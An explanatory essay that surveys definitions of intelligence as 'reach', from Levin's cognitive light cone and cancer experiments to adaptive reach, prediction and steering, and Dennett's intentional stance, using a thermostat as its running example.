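# Defining intelligence by how much of the world a system can reliably take into account and affect

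## What it means to define intelligence by how much of the world a system can handle

Researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some 70 candidates from dictionaries, psychologists and computer scientists, ranging from "the capacity to acquire capacity" to whatever intelligence tests measure. One family of proposals measures intelligence by *reach*, meaning how much of the world a system can take into account and affect while the result stays predictable. The system can be an animal, a single cell, a company, a computer program, or a thermostat wired to a heater, and part of the appeal of these proposals is that they put such different things on one scale.

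This definition combines ideas from different authors, each of whom would state the whole differently, so "reach" is best treated as the name of a family of related ideas. The broadest comes from the biologist Michael Levin, whose *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019) draws a boundary, the "cognitive light cone", around the events that a system can "measure, model, and try to affect". Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, views intelligence as the ability to predict and influence the future, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025). Work on "empowerment" measures, in bits, how much a system's actions can influence what it later observes. Other work examines the range of starting conditions from which a process still arrives at the same small set of outcomes.

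A system takes something into account when a change in that thing changes what the system does. It affects something when a change in the system's actions changes that thing. The result is predictable when it stays within stated limits even as conditions vary.

### A heater as a worked example

Suppose a heater with a thermostat can keep a room within one degree of 20 °C when the outdoor temperature is between −10 and 20 °C. The thermostat repeatedly compares the thermometer's reading with 20, switching the heater on when the room is too cold and off once the gap has closed. Levin places this kind of loop near the bottom of a continuum that runs up to complex thought. He uses "goal" as engineers do, to mean a state that a feedback process works to reach or keep, without claiming that the system consciously wants anything. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton – The Definition of Intelligence* summarises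 a 2016 note in which Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, proposed that a system has a goal when treating it as having one helps an observer understand its behaviour.

A *state* is one complete way the relevant part of the world could be, and the *state space* is the set of all such ways. Suppose only three things matter: the outdoor temperature, from −10 to 20 °C in whole degrees (31 values); the indoor temperature, from 15 to 25 °C in whole degrees (11 values); and whether the heater is on or off (2 values). The state space then has 31 × 11 × 2 = 682 states. The room is at 19, 20 or 21 °C in 186 of them, and these form the heater's *target set*. A *disturbance* is a change from outside the system that would alter the outcome if the system did not respond, such as an open window or a cold front.

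The heater's range is limited at both ends. When it is below −10 °C outside, the room loses heat faster than the heater can supply it, and on a hot day the thermostat can only leave the heater off. Adding a cooling unit widens the range at the warm end because the system can then cool the room as well as heat it.

A weather forecast lets a heater start before the room cools. If the temperature outside drops by 20 degrees in an hour, a heater that responds only to the indoor thermometer starts after the room has begun to cool, and the room may leave its one-degree band before the heater can warm it again. Using a forecast this way is an example of model predictive control, in which a controller uses a model of the process to predict what will happen next. *Business World Model* (2026) traces the idea to Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model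 of that system". The plain thermostat shows that such a model can be very simple when conditions change slowly.

If the system had a much more powerful heater and a broken sensor that gave random readings, it could push the room further from its natural temperature than before. It would affect more, but its reach would be smaller because nobody could count on finding the room at 20 °C.

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, gives a formula that puts numbers on the example. "Adaptive reach" is

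A(π; μ) = E[S_e(π)], with each environment e drawn from μ.

Here μ is a reference list of environments with their frequencies, S_e(π) is the probability that system π achieves its goal in environment e, and E takes the average. If μ spreads outdoor temperatures evenly from −20 to 40 °C, the original heater succeeds over 30 of those 60 degrees, so its adaptive reach is 0.5. Adding cooling that works up to 35 °C raises it to 0.75. But if μ covers only −10 to 20 °C, the heater alone scores 1, and adding cooling does not raise the score. Djordjevic acknowledges that someone has to choose the goal and the list of environments, since physics alone does not supply them.

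### Three meanings of "predictable"

Suppose the sensor sticks at 15 °C instead of giving random readings. The heater then never switches off, and the room overheats the same way every time. A visitor who knew about the fault could forecast the result quite well. Whether this heater is "predictable" depends on the definition, and authors define the word differently.

Some use "predictable" to mean that people can anticipate a system's results, such as its performance and safety, without having to foresee every step. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses the word this way. Its main example compares six AI systems that drive cars, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. One system's performance depends on how winding the road is and another's on fog, so a passenger who knows the route or the weather can tell which trips are risky. For two of the six, no simple rule based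 on bends and fog predicts performance. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) is instead about how far users *feel* able to predict a system, and they can feel this and be wrong.

Others mean that the system can predict the world, as the heater with the forecast can. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) predictable if it can recognise when it is itself likely to fail, so that its stated confidence matches its success rate.

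"Reliably" can also mean that the system behaves consistently when the same situation is repeated. Rabanser and colleagues treat this separately as "consistency", and give the example of an insurance agent that approves a claim on one run and denies the identical claim on the next. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a way to measure it by splitting error into bias squared, which reflects a steady miss, and variance, which reflects scatter between tries. *Error-incoherence* is the share of error due to variance. A heater set to 20 °C that always leaves the room at 22 °C has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. If it instead leaves the room at 18 °C half the time and 22 °C the other half, its total error is still 4, but all of it comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

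Reach concerns results, so it needs the observer's meaning, applied to the outcome rather than to each step. For example, a spectator who cannot guess the chess program Stockfish's next move can still be nearly certain that it will beat a human opponent. Consistency helps but is not enough, because the heater with the stuck sensor is consistent and still misses its target. A system's own forecasts can help it hit the target, but they belong under what the system takes into account.

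### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write on the dangers of advanced AI, similarly divide the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering towards some outcomes over others. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but people group them together because each turns some other kind of energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise define intelligence by what it does.

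Predictions can be scored almost objectively. Suppose a system correctly judges that the sky will be blue with probability 80% and grey with probability 20%. If its score is the probability it gave to what then happened, an honest report scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while a report of 100% blue scores 0.8, so the rule rewards overconfidence. Scoring by the logarithm of the probability fixes this. In base 2, the honest report averages −0.72 and a report of 95% blue averages −0.92, while a report of 100% blue incurs an infinite penalty the first time the sky is grey. Among rules that reward honest reports, only the logarithm gives the same total whether one treats the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two.

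Yudkowsky and Soares draw their central contrast, between prediction and steering, from this. Good predictors who start with the same information converge because their predictions are checked against the same reality. Good steerers need not converge, because the same skill can serve different goals, as when equally able generals fight on opposing sides. They support this point with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which roughly implies that anything that pursues outcomes without waste behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and a *utility function*, a ranking of outcomes that also determines how they trade off. Evidence can correct the probabilities, but nothing comparable corrects the utility function.

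Two households with the same forecast and equipment may set their thermostats to different temperatures, one to 20 °C and the other to 16 °C. We can't tell whether a room at 16 °C is a success or a failure without knowing the setting. Any measure of how much of the world a system can handle must therefore take the system's goal as an input, and a high score doesn't mean the goal is a good one.

The division between predicting and steering describes kinds of work and does not imply that a machine has a separate part for each. Predicting the physical world well can require experiments, and running experiments involves steering. For example, someone who is halfway through building an apparatus and finds that it needs stronger magnets must change plans. Neither kind of work seems to be enough on its own. Djordjevic points out that a system could track irrelevant fluctuations perfectly, or have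 a large effect on its surroundings while remaining brittle and short-sighted, and would not count as intelligent in either case.

### Uncertainty in bits

*Entropy* measures uncertainty about a state. Its formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible states and p is the probability of each. The 80/20 forecast in the sky example has an entropy of 0.72 bits, the same number as before without its minus sign. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely states have 2 bits, and a state that someone knows for sure has 0.

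The *mutual information* between M and Z is the number of bits by which knowing M reduces uncertainty about Z: I(M; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | M), where H(Z | M) is the uncertainty about Z that remains once M is known. If a room is equally likely to be at any of eight temperatures, its entropy is 3 bits. A thermometer that tells all eight apart carries 3 bits about the room. One that shows only "cold" or "warm", each covering four of the temperatures, carries 1 bit, and the broken sensor, whose readings are random, carries none.

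Djordjevic uses these quantities to separate useful information from mere storage. In a toy task, a hidden bit determines which of two actions keeps an agent safe, and a second bit is irrelevant. An agent that stores only the hidden bit has 1 bit in memory and 1 bit of mutual information with what matters. An agent that memorises both has 2 bits in memory, but only 1 is useful. Both act perfectly in training. An agent that stores only the irrelevant bit has no useful information and is right half the time. Djordjevic also tested the agents in 1,000 environments with varying amounts of irrelevant detail. Adaptive reach was 1.00 for the first agent, 0.54 for the memoriser and 0 for the third. Djordjevic built the task to make the point, so these results illustrate it rather than test it. They do show that two systems can hold equal information about what matters in one setting and still differ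 greatly in how widely they can use it.

### Rival definitions, and how to choose

A *mechanism definition* calls a system intelligent because of the kind of process that produces its behaviour, so two systems that behave alike could differ in intelligence. Agüera y Arcas, who rejects such definitions, gives the example of researchers who hold that real reasoning requires explicitly manipulating symbols.

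A *score definition* equates intelligence with performance on a specified set of tasks or environments. In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure, while Legg and Hutter define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments".

The categories overlap. Djordjevic's adaptive reach is an average over environments, which looks like a score, but the full definition also requires useful structure inside the system.

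Because a definition is partly a decision about how to use a word, evidence alone cannot prove one correct. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap met the same difficulty with "probability" and proposed to ask how satisfactory a definition is when it replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. He gave four criteria:

- *Similarity*: the new concept fits most cases in which people already use the word.
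- *Exactness*: the rules for its use are precise enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
- *Fruitfulness*: it helps researchers to formulate general laws.
- *Simplicity*: it is as simple as the other three allow.

The similarity criterion allows a definition to depart somewhat from a word's older meaning. For example, zoologists exclude whales from their concept of fish, though the older word included them, and this makes the concept more useful to science. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applies the four criteria to six definitions of intelligence, looking for one that allows a fair comparison of humans and AI.

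| Intelligence as | In its favour, according to Chen | Against it, according to Chen |
|---|---|---|
| IQ test scores | Easy to test; fruitful in psychology | High AI scores may not carry over to real situations; leaves out animals and infants |
| Solving complex problems | Simple; matches how AI researchers measure progress | "Complex" has no exact meaning |
| Maximising reward | Simple; fruitful in machine learning | Outside rewards favour short-sighted behaviour; inner rewards are hard to compare |
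| Adapting to environments | Close to a consensus among experts | So broad that it takes in bacteria |
| Learning efficiently | Testable; shifts attention from results to the learning process | Would rank children above adults |
| Predicting | Testable and simple | Would count a weather-forecasting system as intelligent |

Chen thinks prediction comes closest of the six definitions, but adds a requirement that an intelligent agent must benefit in some way from its forecasts as well as make them accurately. If two people foresee rain and only one takes an umbrella, only that person benefits from the forecast. This requirement brings the definition closer to one based on prediction and steering, but makes it somewhat less exact, since Chen concedes that observers can disagree about what counts as a benefit. Carnap's criteria are also unweighted, so a reader who cares more about exactness than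 Chen does could rank the six definitions differently.

Reach does well on fruitfulness if Carnap was right that quantities are generally more useful to science than yes-or-no categories. On similarity it has the same problem as adaptation, because it gives a thermostat a small amount of intelligence and a thermostat with a bigger furnace slightly more. Levin accepts that a thermostat has a little intelligence and treats cognition as a matter of degree even in the simplest systems. Exactness is harder to judge, because "how much of the world" becomes a number only after someone has chosen which variables to count, which conditions to include and how near to 20 °C is near enough.

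## Intelligence as the size of a system's goals in space and time

Levin decides what to count by looking at a system's goals. In the 2019 paper, he places a system's boundary at the most distant events, in space and time, that it can measure and tries to regulate. The heater's boundary extends roughly to the walls of one room and a few minutes ahead, while a person's may extend across a whole country and several decades.

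Levin studies how embryos take shape and how animals regrow lost parts, and he arrived at this measure by asking what makes many cells one individual. An axolotl, a kind of salamander, can regrow a limb wherever it is cut, and growth stops once the limb is complete. A single cell can run short of food, but having the wrong number of fingers is an error that exists only at the scale of the limb, and the regrowing tissue corrects it. Levin therefore defines an individual as a set of parts that work together towards a goal, and compares individuals by the size of their goals.

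### The loop and the diagram

Every goal in this scheme depends on a feedback loop like a thermostat's, called test-operate-test-exit. The system compares some condition with a set point (test), acts to reduce any gap (operate), measures again (test), and stops when the gap has closed (exit). A cell, for example, uses chemical reactions to run such a loop when it keeps the concentration of a substance within the range it can survive.

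The simplest loop deals only with what is happening at the system's surface right now. Levin hypothesizes that evolution gradually extended it. A delay between input and output works as a primitive memory. For example, a swimming bacterium compares the nutrient level around it now with the level a moment ago, so it can head towards food. Learned associations let an animal respond to the early sign of an event before the event arrives. Cells that connect with one another can respond to events many cells away.

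Much of that connection runs through gap junctions, channels that join the inside of one cell directly to the inside of the next. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), which Levin co-wrote, gives the example of an injury that sends a spike of calcium through a group of cells. Nothing in the calcium shows where it came from, so a cell that receives it through a gap junction cannot tell its neighbour's injury from its own. The group now holds information about damage that most of its cells did not experience directly, and it can respond as a unit.

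To compare such different systems, Levin plots them on one diagram. The vertical axis is time, with the present in the middle, the past below it and the future above. The horizontal axis stands for all three dimensions of space, with the system at the centre. Each system has an outline that extends down as far as its memory goes, up as far as it can anticipate, and sideways as far as the events it tries to influence.

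A tick's outline is tiny, because a tick senses and affects only what is right beside it and has little memory or foresight. A dog's outline extends further into the past than into the future, since dogs remember a good deal but plan very little. In Levin's view, events a few miles away or two weeks ahead cannot matter to a dog. Humans can remember around 100 years, anticipate decades ahead, and sometimes act on the scale of the planet.

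The term "cognitive light cone" comes from relativity, where a light cone separates the events that a signal sent from here and now could reach from those it could not. These cones can also overlap within one body. A swarm, each animal in it, and that animal's organs and cells all have their own cones, and their goals may conflict.

Levin calls the metric "semi-quantitative", which fits because the diagram can show that a human's outline is larger than a tick's, but not by what factor. The diagram puts all three spatial dimensions on one axis, so it is unclear how to plot a system that manages a wide, thin layer of soil against one that manages a deep well. There is no set procedure for deriving an outline from observations, and the dog's outline is based on general familiarity with dogs. Levin lists filling in the diagrams with behavioural data from real organisms and AI agents as future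 research, and acknowledges that finding out what a system's goals are also takes substantial experimental work.

### The size of a goal is different from the range of the senses

In the 2019 paper, the boundary sometimes encloses whatever a system can measure and influence, and sometimes what the system is trying to achieve. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, clarifies that distances on the diagram show the size of the goals a system can represent and work towards, not how far away it can sense.

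How far a system can perceive and how far its goals extend can differ enormously. On a dark night a person can see the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, but has no plans for it. An official running a vaccination campaign from a windowless office can see only the room but has a goal that spans a continent. On the 2022 reading, the official has the larger outline.

Basing the measure on goals makes it more interesting but harder to use. An experimenter can find out how far a dog can hear by playing sounds at different distances, but has to infer the dog's goals. Levin accepts this and treats how much agency a system has as an empirical question, to be answered by finding which description of the system best helps us predict and control it. This is a variant of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance".

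The 2022 paper also separates the size of a goal from the skill with which a system pursues it. Within a given space of possibilities, Levin takes intelligence to be roughly proportional to a system's ability to use memory and prediction to avoid getting stuck at a point that is only locally best. For example, a dog that sees food through a fence may have to walk away from the food to reach the gate. A dog that keeps pushing at the fence has a goal of the same size but doesn't reach the food. So even in Levin's own work, a large light cone is at most part of what makes a system intelligent.

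### Caring about what one cannot reach

Doctor and colleagues define "stress" as the gap between a system's present condition and its best one, "care" as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the degree to which a system can identify and seek that relief. On these definitions, what a system can care about is central to how intelligent it is.

Doctor and colleagues draw two cones. The physical cone contains the states that a system could reach from its current state under the laws of physics, and the past states that could have influenced it. The care cone contains the states that matter to the system. A walker could crush any ant on the path, so the ants' survival falls within the walker's physical cone, but it falls outside the care cone if the walker never thinks about ants. They also allow a system to care about things too distant in space or time for it to interact with. People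 who worry about the eventual death of the sun may be an example.

A care cone can grow when a system starts to respond to the stress of others. In the simplest case, a sensor that monitored only the system's own condition starts to detect another's too, as if the heater had a second thermometer in the flat next door and worked to keep both rooms warm. Doctor and colleagues extend this to all sentient beings with the Bodhisattva vow, a Buddhist commitment to seek awakening for their sake. They present the vow as a design principle for building more intelligent systems.

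If caring about a distant state is enough, anyone who sincerely takes the vow gets an almost unlimited care cone, even if no one is better off as a result. Doctor and colleagues partly guard against this by elsewhere describing care as being "willing and able to spend energy to monitor and control". But that condition conflicts with letting the care cone include things the system can never interact with.

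The other problem is that a system can have a large cone without being compassionate. A dictator who wants to control what every citizen does must keep track of millions of people and respond to what they do, and this goal may be as large as that of a doctor who wants all of them to be healthy. The size of a system's goals therefore cannot by itself establish the link between intelligence and compassion that Doctor and colleagues are looking for.

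### What cancer shows

The most developed experimental case for the light cone concerns cancer. In healthy tissue, cells exchange electrical signals with their neighbours through gap junctions, and together they maintain an organ. Levin argues that a cell cut off from these signals can no longer detect distant events or coordinate with distant cells, so its boundary shrinks to its own surface and the rest of the body becomes part of its surroundings. The cell then goes back to behaving like its single-celled ancestors, dividing as much as possible and moving to wherever conditions are best.

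The boundary also shrinks in time. Healthy cells help make repairs that keep a human body going for up to about 100 years, far longer than many of the cells live, whereas a tumour may kill its host, and so itself, within a year. On this account, a cancer cell is no more selfish than a healthy one, but it works for a smaller self.

Levin therefore predicts that disrupting communication between cells can trigger cancer even when their genes are undamaged, and that restoring it can suppress cancer even when the cells carry harmful genes.

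Experiments on tadpoles support both claims. A living cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, which depolarisation reduces and hyperpolarisation increases. In one set of experiments that Levin cites, researchers depolarised a particular population of cells in genetically normal tadpoles, and ordinary pigment cells began to behave like metastatic cancer. Chance determined which animals were affected, but within each animal either all the pigment cells converted or none did. In other experiments, researchers gave tadpoles human oncogenes, which normally cause tumours. Hyperpolarisation, either permanent or switched on by light, prevented these tumours.

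Other findings point to separation between cells as the cause. Drugs that block gap junctions can induce tumours. A plastic barrier placed between cells can also induce them, but the same plastic in powdered form does not, which suggests that the barrier is responsible rather than the plastic's chemistry. Embryonic surroundings can bring cancer cells back to forming normal tissue.

These results show that a change in voltage can produce cancer-like behaviour without a mutation, and can stop a cancer-causing gene from having its usual effect. They are weaker evidence about goals, because nobody measured the size of a cell's goals before and after the change. Levin infers from the cells' behaviour that their goals shrank. A simpler account would be that voltage is one of the signals that restrain cell division, and that depolarisation removes this restraint. Both accounts predict tumours when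 communication fails and fewer tumours when it returns. The 2019 paper also explained the tadpole experiments only after they had been done.

Intermediate cases would provide a sharper test. Levin expects the boundary to shrink gradually, and points to teratomas, tumours that can contain teeth, hair and muscle without forming a working embryo. If researchers slowly weakened the connections between cells, the light-cone account would predict that the tissue first stops correcting errors in the shape of the whole organ, and only later stops correcting errors in small structures within it. The brake account gives no particular reason to expect that order.

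Cancer also shows how much the size of a system's goals can differ from the size of its effects. A cancer that spreads from the skin to the lungs and liver affects more of the body than the healthy skin cells did, but according to Levin, its cells have smaller goals.

### Measuring how efficiently a system searches

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, offer a measure that does produce a number. They treat a living thing as searching a "problem space", which is a state space in which some states solve its problem. The measure compares the cost of its search with the cost of wandering at random:

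search efficiency = log₁₀(cost of random search ÷ cost of the organism's search).

If random wandering would use 1,000 units of energy to find food and an amoeba uses 5, the ratio is 200 and the score is about 2.3. Each extra point means the organism finds food with a tenth of the energy.

Chis-Ciure and Levin model amoebas that crawl towards a chemical signal and flatworms that regrow their heads in a barium solution. Under assumptions chosen to underestimate intelligence, they find that these organisms search between 200 and a sextillion (10²¹) times more efficiently than chance, giving scores from about 2.3 to 21.

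Barium blocks the channels through which potassium passes in and out of cells. When researchers put planarian flatworms in it, their heads burst, but the worms then grow new heads that tolerate barium. This is striking because the worms have no natural experience of barium. Levin reports that they adapt by changing the activity of relatively few genes, and argues that their cells do not turn over fast enough for natural selection to have found the solution by trial and error.

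Blind search would be hopeless. If the worm had to find one particular set of 5 genes out of 20,000, there would be about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ possible sets, and trying one every second would take around 60 times the age of the universe.

A system with a small goal can search more efficiently than one with a large goal. The amoeba's goal is only a short crawl away, yet it does at least 200 times better than chance. A government that tries to end poverty across a continent has a far larger goal but may do little better than chance at choosing policies. The light cone measures how much a system is trying to achieve, not how efficiently it gets there. Search efficiency is therefore closer to the skill that Levin called intelligence in 2022.

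One difficulty is that the score depends on the space the observer chooses. If the worm had to pick its 5 genes from 40,000 instead of 20,000, a random search would have about 32 times as many sets to try, and the worm's score would rise by 1.5 even if its own effort stayed the same. Random wandering is also an easy standard to beat. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl gets there much faster than one that moves at random, so it would earn a positive score unless another condition excluded it.

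Chis-Ciure and Levin also restate the light cone in passing, and their version changes it a good deal. They describe it as the scale of the goal state that a system can "reliably achieve" despite obstacles, whereas under the 2019 definition the system only had to try. Someone who spends 40 years trying to abolish war, and fails, has a huge cone under the 2019 definition and a much smaller one under theirs. Of all the versions, theirs is the closest to reach, because the system has to be able to achieve the goal.

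### A cone with many dimensions, applied to machines

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, now call the two-axis diagram a useful approximation. They treat the cone as having many dimensions, which include:

- how far away the system can control things
- how far back it remembers and how far ahead it anticipates
- how large and complex its goals are
- how many different means it has of achieving them
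- how complex the problem spaces are in which it works
- which outcomes and other beings fall within its "radius of care".

The size of a system's goals in space need not match their size in time. A honey bee can navigate over a relatively large area but has little temporal depth, so its goals may be large in space but small in time.

This is surely more accurate than a single outline, but it loses some of the diagram's appeal. With six or more separate quantities, we can't say which of two systems has the larger cone unless one is ahead on all of them. Pezzulo and Levin still say that, as a first approximation, a more extended cone goes with a greater ability to solve hard problems flexibly. That claim requires a way to combine the dimensions, or at least evidence that they usually increase together.

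They intend the cone to cover machines as well as living things, and ask how engineers could build machines whose cones keep expanding. Their answer takes five principles from biology. Parts at every scale should have some autonomy. The system should assemble itself from active components and keep rebuilding its abilities. It should exploit the physical constraints of its body. Signals should run throughout it, so that the parts can organise themselves and large goals can steer small ones. (Levin's laboratory receives research funding from Astonishing Labs, a company that hopes to work on AI inspired by biology.)

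Levin suggested in 2019 that significant general AI might not be possible until machines are, at their core, homeostatic systems, whose goal is to keep their own condition within bounds. AI systems have since become very capable without such a core. Levin also predicted in that paper that truly adaptable robots will need parts with goals of their own, and that some of those parts will occasionally defect, as cancer cells do. That prediction is still open. Levin thinks the parts of current robots don't defect because they are reliable but "very dumb".

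Today's AI agents are hard to place on the diagram. A user can ask an agent to plan a city's water supply for the next century, and the agent may work on the plan for an hour and then stop. The requested goal covers a city and 100 years, but the agent's own goal may be only to finish a document within the hour. With more dimensions, one can record both the large problem space and the short period of activity, but one must still decide which goal to measure.

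### Whether cells have goals, and how large

All of these versions assume that a system has goals and that an observer can find out what they are. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, reject this assumption for most living things. They criticise the view that every organism, with or without a nervous system, has a capacity for goal-directed and self-determined activity, and they quote Levin's 2022 definition of agency as an example. They argue that humans and perhaps a few other animals can represent their goals in their minds, but that everything else that looks like goal-seeking is adaptation, which natural selection produced and which works through feedback mechanisms that biologists can take apart and test.

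Of DiFrisco and Gawne's arguments, the one about evidence matters most for the light cone. A stem cell turning into a specialised cell doesn't show that this was its goal, any more than its death would show that its goal was to die. Defining a goal as a state that a system reaches from many starting points and returns to after a disturbance is too broad, because animals tend towards death whatever happens to them, and anything with mass tends to end up on the ground. DiFrisco and Gawne conclude that a goal explains nothing unless researchers can link it to some detectable feature of the system other than the outcome.

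They also reject Levin's argument that because minds evolved gradually, they must have had simpler precursors that differed from them only in degree. Flight also evolved gradually, but saying that the wingless ancestors of birds could fly a little explains nothing.

The argument about evidence is a bigger problem for a measure of goal size than for general claims about agency, because the measure needs one particular goal. For example, a skin cell that divides when the cell beside it dies might have the goal of replacing that neighbour, which covers a tiny fraction of a millimetre and perhaps a day. Or its goal might be to maintain the skin, which covers the whole surface of the body for about 80 years. The cell does the same thing in either case, but the second goal lasts nearly 30,000 times as long.

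The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error. Ball argues that agency names a phenomenon, like photosynthesis or the melting of ice, and that a phenomenon can be real even though molecules and natural selection fully account for it. Foxes have adapted to chase hares, but we can't predict from this which way a hare will turn, or whether a fox with young to look after will give chase at all. Ball also points out that cells correct errors when they copy DNA, and that something can only be an error if it falls short of a goal.

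Ball concedes that the critics have made "a good point" about how to identify goals, but replies that a fox's goal is uncontroversially to catch the hare, even if the hare escapes, and that scientists can detect the brain circuits that govern the chase. This is a fair defence of the claim that foxes have goals, but it does not defend Levin's measure, and Ball never mentions the light cone or the size of goals. A fox running after a hare may be trying to catch this hare, which takes minutes and spans a few fields, or to raise its cubs, which takes months. Ball's argument works equally well for both, so we cannot use it to work out how large the fox's goals are.

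Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, see a limited place for goals in biology and run into the same difficulty. They write that a cheetah's goal can equally legitimately be described as catching prey or producing offspring, because goals are always relative to a time horizon. They avoid the problem by considering only survival and reproduction. Levin can't do the same, because the time horizon is one of the things the light cone is meant to measure. If the observer has to choose the horizon first, the measurement partly reflects that choice.

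Bourrat and Barron also propose a test for which living things could have goals. A living thing is a candidate if it could be moved to a random place within its normal environment and still keep itself going and reproduce, without needing to fit into one particular position in something larger. Many cells, most whole organisms and many insect colonies pass. Genes fail, as do most tissues and organs, which survive a move only if someone reconnects them to a blood supply. Applying the test would remove some of the overlapping outlines in Levin's diagram, and the goal of rebuilding a limb would belong to the axolotl, not to the tissue at the stump. Levin could answer that the ability to correct errors is a better sign of a goal than the ability to survive alone. Bourrat and Barron do allow biologists to say that the heart is "for" pumping blood, as a useful shorthand.

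*Mind Everywhere*, a reply closer to Levin's own programme, accepts that causal roles might best explain low-level cases such as homeostasis, with no mention of agency or intelligence, and that natural selection alone could explain many adaptations. It defends the language of minds and goals by arguing that the older approaches cannot adequately explain or extend certain experiments on unusual systems. That position is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper, in which homeostasis is the "atom" from which all larger goals grow. If biologists can leave goals out at the bottom of the scale, someone has to specify where on the scale goals become necessary.

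The best answer to DiFrisco and Gawne comes from planarian flatworms. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe a stable electrical pattern in these worms that indicates how many heads a worm will grow if injured. That number can differ from the number of heads the worm has now. Researchers can rewrite the pattern by altering the worm's electrical state, without editing its genes, and have produced permanently two-headed worms this way. The goal here corresponds to something researchers can detect before the outcome occurs, which is what DiFrisco and Gawne ask for.

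The critics could still call the pattern a mechanism like any other and say that the word "goal" adds nothing. Even then, goal size could be measured, because the pattern would still specify the layout of a worm's body, which has a definite extent. But Levin has no comparable measurement for the dog that cannot care about the next two weeks or the human who plans for the next century, and the outlines of their goals still depend on how an observer interprets what they do.

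## Intelligence as the range of conditions from which an outcome still follows

Levin's outlines depend on knowing what a system is trying to do, and goals are hard to observe. It is easier to observe that some outcomes still happen when the conditions before them change. An axolotl's leg grows back and stops once it is complete, wherever it was cut, and the heater keeps its room near 20 °C on both mild and freezing nights. Another version of reach starts from this observation and says that a system has more reach when the same outcome follows from a wider range of conditions.

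### Predicting where something will end up

Yudkowsky describes the puzzle behind this version in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A visitor to an unfamiliar city gets a lift to the airport from a friend. The visitor cannot tell which way the car will go at each junction, but can confidently predict that it will arrive at the airport. The visitor would make the same prediction if the friend lived elsewhere in the city and had to make different turns.

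People usually predict by starting with the present and working forward. To find out where the planets will be next year, an astronomer takes their current positions and calculates step by step how they will move. The visitor skips the steps and doesn't even need to know where the trip begins, only that the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city.

Yudkowsky does not play chess well enough to tell the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, from those of a lesser grandmaster, and would guess the same move for both. So his belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction that the game will end in one of the huge number of positions in which Kasparov has won, not a prediction of particular moves.

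A reader of the essay objected that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers either, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom: "Is gravity really such a genius?" One reply was that the pinball's ending follows from its chances of bouncing left or right at each bumper, while predicting Kasparov's result also requires knowing that he wants to win. That isn't quite right in principle, because a full list of the chances of each move in every position would also predict the result of the chess game, but nobody has such a list, and knowing what Kasparov wants makes it unnecessary. Another reply was that water never flows uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later, whereas a driver will drive away from the airport to reach a faster road.

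A third reader saw no puzzle. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 °C can predict the room's temperature while the system works, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. On this view, Kasparov, the driver and the thermostat all adjust their actions to the circumstances, which keeps the result the same. This seems right, and it means that a predictable result is a sign of control in general, and that intelligence is at most one kind of control.

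### The intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system from its goals. He compares it with two other ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, we trace the electrical signals through the machine using the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that every part works as designed and follows the program's instructions. From the intentional stance, we assume that the machine is rational, work out what information and goals it has, and ask what the best move would be.

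Even in 1971, the best chess computers were too complex for their designers to predict their moves from the program. Dennett argued that an opponent could still predict them fairly well by treating the machine as a rational player. People do the same with animals. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without studying its brain.

Dennett calls something an intentional system only in relation to a person who is trying to explain or predict it, and he does not claim that the computer really has beliefs and desires. The same person can switch to the physical stance when the machine needs repair. The intentional stance is useful when there is reason to think that a system is well designed for its goals and the other two stances are impractical.

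In the chess example, Dennett uses the computer's goals to predict its next move, and admits that such predictions are "precarious", partly because the opponent may be worse than the computer at finding the best move. Yudkowsky uses goals to predict only the result, which avoids most of this problem because nobody has to find the moves.

Dennett, in *True Believers* (1981), imagines a Martian who can predict everything on Earth from physics alone. The Martian and a human watch Mrs Gardner answer the phone. She asks the caller, who is coming home early with the boss, to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon pull up with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating an enormous number of physical events, so the human's prediction looks like magic to the Martian. The human can skip the calculation because most of those events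 make no difference to the outcome. For example, if the first shop has no wine, the caller can go to another.

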